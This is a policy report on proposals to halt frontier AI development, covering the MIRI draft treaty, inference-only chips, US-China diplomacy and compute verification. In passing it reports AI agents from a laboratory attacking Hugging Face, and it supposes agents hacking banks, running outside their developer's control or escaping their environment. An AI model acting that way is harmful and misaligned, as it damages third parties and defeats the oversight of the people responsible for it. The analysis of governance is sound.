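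A limit on capabilities addresses the danger most directly and leaves harmless models alone, whatever their size. However, nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so the limit may catch a dangerous model too late. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Governments would need an agreed way to measure that difference, which does not exist.

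Limits on research are the only direct way to stop better algorithms from weakening the other limits, but they are the hardest to verify and interfere most with scientific freedom. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a narrower version, in which American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies would look for breaches of rules such as a ban on autonomous AI research. This would leave universities alone but miss anyone working outside the inspected companies.

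### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Its Technical Governance Team published a full draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its 15 articles combine limits on training, chips and research. The team calls its numbers best guesses and expects the halt to last decades if necessary. It wants the halt to apply worldwide because it estimates that a pause by America alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. It estimates that a pause by only America and China would gain a couple of years.

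*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals by the measures they include for controlling new chips. It credits the MIRI draft with eight of ten such measures, more than any other proposal. This slightly overstates what the draft requires, because it mentions a ban on renting chips to non-members only as an option.

**Purpose and definitions (Articles I and II).** Each member agrees not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for this, so Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build it. An accuser then has to prove only the size of the training run, not what the model could do.

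**Institutions (Article III).** An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, sets policy by consensus. A technical body does the daily work under a director-general, whose four-year term can be renewed once. In an emergency, the director-general can immediately change the compute limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of forbidden research, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Under Article XIV, the Council can amend the treaty without the consent of the other members.

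These rules allow quick decisions, but they let China and the United States each veto action against itself. Either could block an inspection on its own territory, for example, because the Council must agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspected site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, handles this better, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. The MIRI draft relies instead on each power's intelligence services to discover what the other is hiding.

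**Training (Article IV).** The draft sets three compute limits.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report the code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

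The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for reporting a model. A model with 11 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would fall just under it, at 6 × (1.1 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, exceeds the limit because its training used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will make models of any given size more capable. People could keep using larger models that already exist.

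The lower limit would affect many harmless researchers. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, that training run costs about $7,000. A university group planning a slightly larger run would need permission from two governments. The technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars, including for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the researchers would still have to apply.

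Article IV also has a gap because it does not specify whether successive training runs on one model count together. A developer could therefore carry out 100 runs just below 10²² FLOP without reporting any of them, which would take about two years on 16 chips. Counting all training of the same model together would close the gap.

**Chips (Articles V to VII).** Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes take to reach the limits, and when Scher and colleagues expect governments to have found those clusters.

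| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

This timetable conflicts with Article V, which gives governments only 120 days to find and move every covered cluster. They would probably miss that deadline for the smallest ones. A longer deadline for clusters below 100 chips would be more realistic and add little danger, because such clusters need months to reach the upper limit.

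After the first inventory, governments would update their lists every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. They would track new chips from the factory onwards and stop production wherever tracking was impossible. The Council could cap yearly production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, which would give countries a reason to join. If inspectors could not confirm that a cluster was doing only permitted work, its owner would have to switch it off.

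**Research (Articles VIII and IX).** The draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, better ways to make AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would decide which of this research to forbid and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish the forbidden research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

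Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it necessary, because the computation needed for a given capability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, 16 chips a year from now could do as much as 48 can today. To keep the same level of protection, the treaty would have to monitor clusters of about five chips after one year and single chips after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

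American law has a precedent for such secrecy in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. It is still unclear whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb, and the Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

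**Checking, disputes and enforcement.** Articles X to XIII provide for inspections, whistleblower protection, a complaints procedure, and enforcement measures ranging from sanctions to military force. The technical body would also test permitted models to see whether the limits need to change.

**Leaving the treaty (Article XV).** The treaty would have no end date. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would first have to give up or disable its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice and no comparable surrender of equipment.

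A country determined to build superintelligence would probably not hand over the machines it needed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after the country left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a superpower would be much harder to pressure. They suggest that America and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or keep important clusters in third countries. But *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that mechanisms for enforcing rules through chips remain largely policy proposals.

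### Objections to the MIRI draft

The most serious objection is that the draft may already be out of date. It limits training much more strictly than the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues justified this on the grounds that models in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. A year later, by Anthropic's own count, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem, writing that if a trained model could substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive measures. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise concludes that limits on training become less relevant once dangerous systems exist. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need rules on what existing models may do, and the MIRI draft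 contains almost none.

Others object to the length of the halt. Amodei spoke of one or two extra years, not decades, and some researchers hope that AI will soon do much of the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the hardest problems, and that more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust. They add that world leaders could shorten a long halt if the research went well. These points are a good reason to prepare for a long halt, but they do not show that decades are necessary.

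Critics also fear that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues admit this danger but consider the current race worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They propose narrow powers, shared control and public reporting as safeguards. But the public would have few ways to enforce these safeguards if both governments on the Council wanted to ignore them.

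The opposite complaint is that the draft allows too much, because a country that kept its chips could break the treaty and quickly build a dangerous system. If governments destroyed existing chips and shut down chip factories, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to preserve the chips because running existing models is valuable and they think monitoring can work.

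### The hardwired pause

In a working paper in early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a compromise between keeping all chips and destroying them. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Governments would register and monitor the older chips, then phase them out once replacements were ready. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarise the paper in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*. Mint published the article in English.

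Training requires operations that running a model does not, such as calculating adjustments to the parameters. A chip without efficient support for those operations could run a model but would be impractical for training. Even more specialized chips, with one model's weights built into the circuits, already exist. Few companies want them while new models appear so often, but a pause would make them more attractive.

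Building the weights into inference chips would also close a loophole. Ordinary inference chips could contribute to reinforcement learning by generating attempts at tasks, which takes about a quarter of the computation. A chip with fixed weights could not be updated as the model changes during training. But developers would find it hard to correct a dangerous flaw in a model built into the hardware.

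The plan depends on there being only a few companies that can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and their mirrors come only from the German company Zeiss. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. High-purity quartz and refined rare earths also come from few places. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian accepts that China is trying to make every component itself but says it is still far from succeeding.

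Cheating on a large scale would also be hard to hide. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. A cheat would have to disguise what the chips were doing for that whole time. By the same estimate, a country that gave 12 months' notice under the MIRI draft but kept its chips could complete two such runs before it left.

Eichengreen and colleagues claim that a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The table shows how much this matters by giving the number of today's chips needed after ten years to repeat, in the same amount of time, a run that takes 100,000 chips now.

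| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Chips needed after ten years |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | about 1,700 |
| 2 times | about 100 |
| 3 times | 2 |

If efficiency kept tripling each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues use, the pause would fail well before the decade was over. Progress might slow because researchers would have fewer chips to test new methods on. But in their article, Eichengreen and colleagues do not propose a ban on research, and existing models could still help researchers find better algorithms. A ten-year pause therefore seems plausible only if progress in algorithms slows sharply or governments also limit research.

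As an exception, the plan would let researchers use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work in "scientific preserves" under international control. The preserves could allow safety experiments that cannot be run on inference-only chips. They would also concentrate dangerous equipment and expertise in a few places, so they would need at least as much security as a frontier laboratory.

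Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the pause might also fail if governments did not find enough of the existing chips, or if American or Chinese leaders lost patience. They also acknowledge that developers of approved models could become monopolists, because no newcomer could train a competing model. They propose regulating these developers, which would have to keep prices down for as long as the pause lasted. On hidden chips, Fithian points out that expensive equipment leaves sales and tax records, though he accepts that the tools for checking how chips are used still need work.

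The hardwired pause does have one clear advantage over a halt on training alone. Chip makers would stop adding to the stock of training-capable chips, so much less compute overhang would build up.

### *A Narrow Path*

ControlAI, which drafted the British bill on superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. The plan aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It relies more than the other designs on forbidding certain capabilities and activities. Governments would prohibit AI that can escape from its environment and AI that improves other AI at machine speed. They would license powerful models and use training compute as one indication of how generally capable a model might be. A treaty would then create an international commission, a court and a shared research laboratory.

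These rules cover automated research more directly than the MIRI draft's compute limits do, but they are harder to apply because a developer cannot easily prove that a model is unable to escape. ControlAI therefore proposes that developers justify the safety of their systems in advance, with compute limits as a second safeguard. This puts the burden of proof on the people who know most about the system. Regulators would still have to judge arguments about abilities that nobody can measure well.

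### Agreements that wait for a warning

Governments could also negotiate a halt now but bring it into force only after an agreed warning sign, such as AI doing most of a laboratory's research. Those that doubt the danger might find this easier to accept, because they would give up nothing until the sign appeared.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose something similar for the United States alone. The government would specify in advance when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed that point would get incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that such a slowdown would do more good than harm, so they recommend preparations that would be useful either way, including better verification technology. AI Futures Project's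 *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simpler emergency measure, under which companies could temporarily have to use all their computing power to run models for outside customers. A treaty could require the same in response to a warning.

A pause triggered by a warning sign may begin too late. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must halt development before anyone trains a dangerous system, and that no method reliably predicts when that will happen. *AI breakout time* adds that each new model helps build the next, so the closer AI is to being dangerous when a pause begins, the less time a cheater needs to build a dangerous system. Supporters could choose an earlier warning sign, but the agreement would then lose much of its appeal to governments that want to wait.

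A good trigger must also be easy to observe. In the Second London Naval Treaty of 1936, the United States, Britain and France limited the guns on new battleships to 14 inches, but agreed to allow 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted the limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and everyone could see that the condition had been met. The share of research done by AI is much harder for outsiders to establish. If the United States and China both had to agree that the trigger had been met, either could block the halt.

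### One project instead of many

A jointly run project would let governments continue frontier development without a race. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, whose members would jointly develop advanced AI, share the benefits and forbid such development everywhere else. Others have called for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, though some versions would let private developers continue.

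A monopoly like MAGIC could stop whenever its scientists found a problem, without fear that a rival would overtake it. But it would still need a worldwide halt on other projects, and therefore most of the same inspections as the MIRI draft. It would also put extraordinary power in one place. Scher and colleagues object that an international body would know no better than a company how to make superintelligence safe. Supporters can reply that it would at least have time to find out, provided its members did not rush it.

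The leading country would have to give up its advantage, and past experience is discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work, but wanted to keep its own bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. CERN, founded in 1954, succeeded partly because its members were not sharing a weapon.

### The designs side by side

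| Design | Main restriction | Intended length | What may continue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, undeclared clusters, some research | Until the danger has passed, perhaps decades | Existing models, small training runs, applied research | Few controls on what existing models do |
| Hardwired pause | Production of chips fit for training | A decade or more | Approved models, research in scientific preserves | Fails early if training keeps becoming much more efficient |
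| *A Narrow Path* | Dangerous capabilities, AI that improves AI | 20 years | Licensed and less capable systems | Capabilities are hard to measure |
| Triggered agreement | Whatever members choose in advance | Begins with the warning sign | All work until then | The warning may come too late |
| Joint project | Advanced development outside the project | No fixed length | Development inside the project, narrow AI elsewhere | Concentrates power and needs great trust |

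Governments could combine these designs. For example, the MIRI draft's research limits would make the hardwired pause last longer, and inference-only chips would make the draft's monitoring easier.

America and China could also start with much smaller commitments. Scher and colleagues describe a path on which the two countries first promise not to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance. Binding limits would come later. Amodei similarly considers a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most achievable agreement, followed by joint testing before release and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*. The early steps would stop very little dangerous development,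 but they would give the two governments practice in exchanging information before either had to rely on it.

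## Bringing governments into an agreement

A halt on frontier AI would need both the United States and China, because they host nearly all the leading developers. Other governments also have influence, but they cannot order those developers to stop, and most could stay out without ruining the halt.

| Governments | Source of influence | Limit of that influence |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | They can order the leading developers to stop | Each fears that the other will continue |
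| Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany | Their companies make advanced chips, memory, or the equipment and materials for making chips | Existing chips keep working for years |
| The EU, India, Japan, Brazil and other large markets | They can keep a company's products out | A company can use a model for its own research without selling it |

### The American position

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he said his government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, he again opposed global regulation and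 anything else that might restrain AI, and said that the United States would not let it happen, according to Interfax-Ukraine. He accepted that the technology has some bad elements that need careful management.

Trump argues that AI will be bigger than the industrial revolution, that America is ahead, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". If the prize is that large, a country does better by racing even if its rival would agree to stop, so promises from China would not change his mind. However, a verified halt on both sides would preserve the American lead, which the country might lose in a race. Supporters of a halt could use this argument with a president who does not believe the warnings about catastrophe. Preserving that lead would make the deal less attractive to China, which would have to accept staying behind.

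Trump objects most strongly to international institutions. He has been willing to sign a voluntary accord with American companies and to discuss AI directly with President Xi Jinping. While he is in office, the United States is therefore more likely to strike a bargain with China than to join a new UN agency.

### The Chinese position

China has not said whether it would slow down if the United States did. When a reporter asked about Dario Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times dismissed the essay in an editorial. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, write that the essay was badly received because Amodei asked for cooperation with China on pacing but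 also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and urged Washington to keep restricting chip sales.

The suspicion is understandable, because an agreement to slow down could make China's disadvantage permanent if the United States continued to deny it chips. Amodei's two requests are consistent from an American point of view, since a larger lead gives American developers more time to be careful. But they make it harder to persuade China that pacing is about safety.

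Chinese officials are more favourable to international rules in general. Guo called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and said the UN should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Xi said during his September visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control, as CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks.

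None of these statements names a limit that China would accept on its own laboratories. China also did not join the leaders who called in September for an international institution built on existing UN mechanisms, although their proposal resembles what Guo says his government wants. China's position is more open than Trump's, but nobody has yet tested it with a specific offer.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

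The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). During Xi's return visit in September, they settled on a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, except that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". In a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it.

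The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese bank, the Chinese government might think the US government had ordered the attack. American officials could use the channel to explain, but only if they knew what had happened. OpenAI needed a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. Chinese officials might also not know about an attack by a Chinese laboratory's agents, since China's filing rules do not cover internal research.

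Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments could remove much of this uncertainty by agreeing on a short list of incidents, such as the theft of model weights, an agent running outside its developer's control, and any cross-border attack. They would also need domestic laws requiring laboratories to report such incidents quickly.

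US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that the dialogue could also cover responses to uncontrollable agents and ways to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state groups. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said both leaders wanted to use the dialogue to prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). These topics are useful, but most concern how people use AI or respond to accidents, and none requires a laboratory to stop a training run.

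### Shenzhen and the G20

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, around the APEC summit of 18 and 19 November, and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The public account comes from Bessent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

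This goes beyond the 2024 agreement between the two countries, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not explain what makes an operation "major", or how much a person must do to be "involved". An officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds might satisfy the rule as he stated it. He also did not say how either country would check the other's compliance, which would be difficult because the decisions are made inside secret military systems.

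Neither government has announced any limit on training, chips or automated research as a result of the meeting. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips only days before. The Shenzhen meeting therefore shows that the two leaders can agree on a principle that requires little of them, whereas a halt would require each to give up something valuable and trust the other to do the same.

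The G20 summit in Florida, due on 14 and 15 December, is unlikely to produce a halt. The United States chairs the meeting and has built its agenda around deregulation, energy and technological innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026). The summit could still give Trump and Xi a fourth meeting in 2026. Both had planned to attend, but Trump later said that China would be represented without saying by whom, according to the Romanian report *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026).

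### Calls by other governments

Norway and Finland have organised the largest group of governments outside the US-China talks. On 21 September, Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb published a call for control of frontier AI. Its first 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission, with both the president and prime minister signing for Finland. By 20 November, 32 countries and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

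The signatories make three requests, which appear in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

1. Companies should write transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help every region obtain the expertise to evaluate AI.
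3. UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The third request is the most relevant to a halt, because a meeting triggered by a dangerous capability could impose one. But the signatories have only agreed to explore the idea. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the text is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

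Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material to make them, but the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. An AI agency that gave the United States and China the same exemption would miss nearly all frontier development.

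Critics also doubt that governments should put so much effort into a new institution. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws now, including laws against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison. Enforcement could punish a careless company sooner than a treaty would. But it would not stop research that is dangerous but legal, and it would depend on the US government being willing to enforce the laws. Governments can, however, enforce their own laws while they negotiate.

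Seventeen countries and ten AI developers endorsed another call at a summit hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The endorsement is no more binding on the developers than the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a common framework for AI risks within a year. Berliner Zeitung reports that the framework would combine safety tests, standards and transparency, with independent tests of advanced models and international reporting of serious incidents. National rules could differ as long as they were compatible. Guterres also wanted comparable assessments and shared terminology, according to WAM (2026).

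His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries could use it to build their own safety institutions, which many of them need. Gill said that rich countries have 500 computer security response teams and low-income countries have six. A country without such a team could do little to protect itself from an escaped agent, even if California and Beijing had strict rules.

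The summit produced an appeal from its hosts, but no binding promises and no known commitment from Washington or Beijing. The hosts hope for about $3 billion to start a fund for poorer countries, but named no donors. Guterres leaves office in December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. Such a framework could help a later halt by giving governments shared tests and definitions. The participants did not discuss military uses of AI, which include some of the projects that would be hardest to bring under a halt.

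Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants her government to buy AI systems only if they have an off switch, and she wants a laboratory to pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. A small country can insist on such terms in its own contracts. They would protect it from systems it has bought, but they would not affect what a laboratory does elsewhere.

### Making market access conditional

Countries with larger markets could demand more. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises an October article in which Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that middle powers make access to their combined markets conditional on mandatory testing before deployment and independent audits. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as possible participants. The group would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and agree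 on red lines in time for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Aguirre likewise wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

Whether a developer would comply depends on what the condition costs it. Suppose that $10 billion of its $40 billion annual revenue comes from these markets. If tests and audits cost $500 million a year, complying is clearly worthwhile. But if the countries demand that it stop automated research, and it expects to lose a lead worth $100 billion as a result, it would rather give up all its sales in those markets for nearly ten years. This comparison overstates the pressure on the developer, because it counts revenue from those markets instead of profit.

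The plan is therefore much better suited to securing tests and audits than a halt. A demand to stop would be more acceptable if it applied to every leading developer at once. But Chinese developers that publish their weights would be hard to exclude, because anyone can download their models.

Companies have also shown that they are willing to stay out of a market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new family of models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. A large coalition would be harder for companies to abandon than the EU alone, but only if its members stayed united. Each member would be tempted to make an exception if a developer offered it early access or a new data centre.

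Middle powers could refuse to buy anything from an AI company unless auditors could examine its internal models as well as the products it sells. If the condition covered only products, it would not affect the most dangerous work, because a developer could submit a harmless chatbot for testing while using a stronger model for secret research. Including internal models would give middle powers some influence over automated research in countries they do not govern, though the US or Chinese government might forbid its companies to admit foreign auditors.

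The countries would also have a lot to lose. Their businesses and hospitals might have to use weaker models, and their security teams might lose tools for finding flaws that attackers could exploit. The United States might retaliate with tariffs. Poorer members might be especially reluctant to exclude products, because the Norwegian-Finnish call, which Kenya and South Africa signed, also asks governments not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

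China offers some governments an alternative. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. If American companies left a market over safety conditions that Chinese companies could avoid, the main result would be more business for the Chinese companies. The coalition would need to apply the same tests to companies from both countries.

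Some middle powers have a stronger form of leverage because chip makers depend on their companies. The Netherlands and Germany, home to ASML and Zeiss, were among the first to sign the Norwegian-Finnish call, while Japan and South Korea were not. If all four threatened to withhold equipment and memory chips, both superpowers would have to take notice. But carrying out the threat would reduce their own companies' sales, and ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a way to press the Dutch. The threat might be more useful as a way to bring the two superpowers to negotiations than as a plan to carry out.

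### How rivals stopped nuclear tests

Guterres told the General Assembly that the United States and China should follow the example of Cold War rivals who came to recognise shared dangers. The halt on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961 and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 show how such rivals can stop a dangerous activity, though they may have to exempt part of it to do so. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests.

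Public fear of fallout did much to start the process that led to the 1958 pause in nuclear testing. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive dust over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. Scientists later found radioactive strontium from tests in milk and children's teeth. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that a network of control posts could detect most tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all just carried out large series of tests, so a temporary halt would do little harm to their weapons programs. All three had stopped testing by early November, without a treaty or inspectors.

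The halt lasted almost three years. Negotiators could not agree on inspections, because an underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Relations worsened when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane that May, and again during the Berlin crisis of 1961.

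On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in little more than two months, including the most powerful ever. It must have prepared many of them during the moratorium, which restricted explosions but not preparations. The American government, which had let some of its own preparations lapse, had almost no time to respond. A halt on AI training alone would similarly allow a compute overhang to build up.

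The United States and the Soviet Union tried again after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had brought them close to nuclear war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up the original hotline, a direct communications link. Less than two months later, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The AI incident channel might also come before a larger agreement, but the 1963 hotline followed a crisis that had frightened both leaders, whereas Trump publicly dismisses the danger that an AI agreement would address.

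The negotiators of the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests to reach an agreement. The United States had wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union had offered no more than three, so the treaty banned only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Radioactive fallout declined sharply, but the arms race continued. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

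Governments negotiating about AI might be tempted to compromise in a similar way, by limiting the largest training runs, which require huge data centres, and leaving out automated research because they could not agree on how to inspect it. In 1963, leaving out underground tests was tolerable because most of them did little harm outside the country that carried them out. A secret project to automate AI research could endanger every country, so leaving out automated research would defeat much of the agreement's purpose.

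## Checking compliance

Governments that want to halt AI training have to work out what they could detect, as the negotiators of the 1963 test ban did, because neither the United States nor China is likely to stop based on a promise alone. Checking a halt would take five steps, some of which are much closer to working than others.

| Step | Works today | Prototype | Only an idea |
|---|---|---|---|
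| Count chips from the factory | Production and sales records | Checking a chip's location by signal delay | A worldwide register of every AI chip |
| Locate data centres | Satellite images and building permits, for large sites | Software that recognises data centres in satellite images | Reliable detection of small sites from outside |
| Confirm what declared chips are doing | Human inspectors; switching chips off | Sensors that recognise training from a chip's power supply | A neutral data centre that tests secret code and data |
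| Look for undeclared chips | Intelligence work; tax and sales records | None | A search that would find every small cluster |
| Protect people who report breaches | Rewards and anonymous channels, as in finance | None | Guaranteed asylum for whistleblowers and their families |

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

An Nvidia H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In real training it spends much of its time waiting for data, so about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is more realistic. That is 3.456 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft treaty would allow, therefore takes

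10²⁴ / (3.456 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 29,000 chip-days,

where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. Dividing 29,000 by the number of chips gives the length of the run in days. These times are about two and a half times as long as those in the MIRI timetable, which assumes that chips run at full theoretical speed.

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Training compute in a year | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
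| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 10 MW |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1 MW |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 100 kW |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 × 10²³ | 16 kW |

A cluster needs about 79 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP within a year. If governments recounted chips every year, they could in principle ignore much smaller clusters. The MIRI draft's threshold of 16 chips is about five times as strict. The margin allows for faster chips, small clusters that work together, and better algorithms. Better algorithms alone would use up the margin in about a year and a half if they kept cutting the necessary computation by two-thirds a year.

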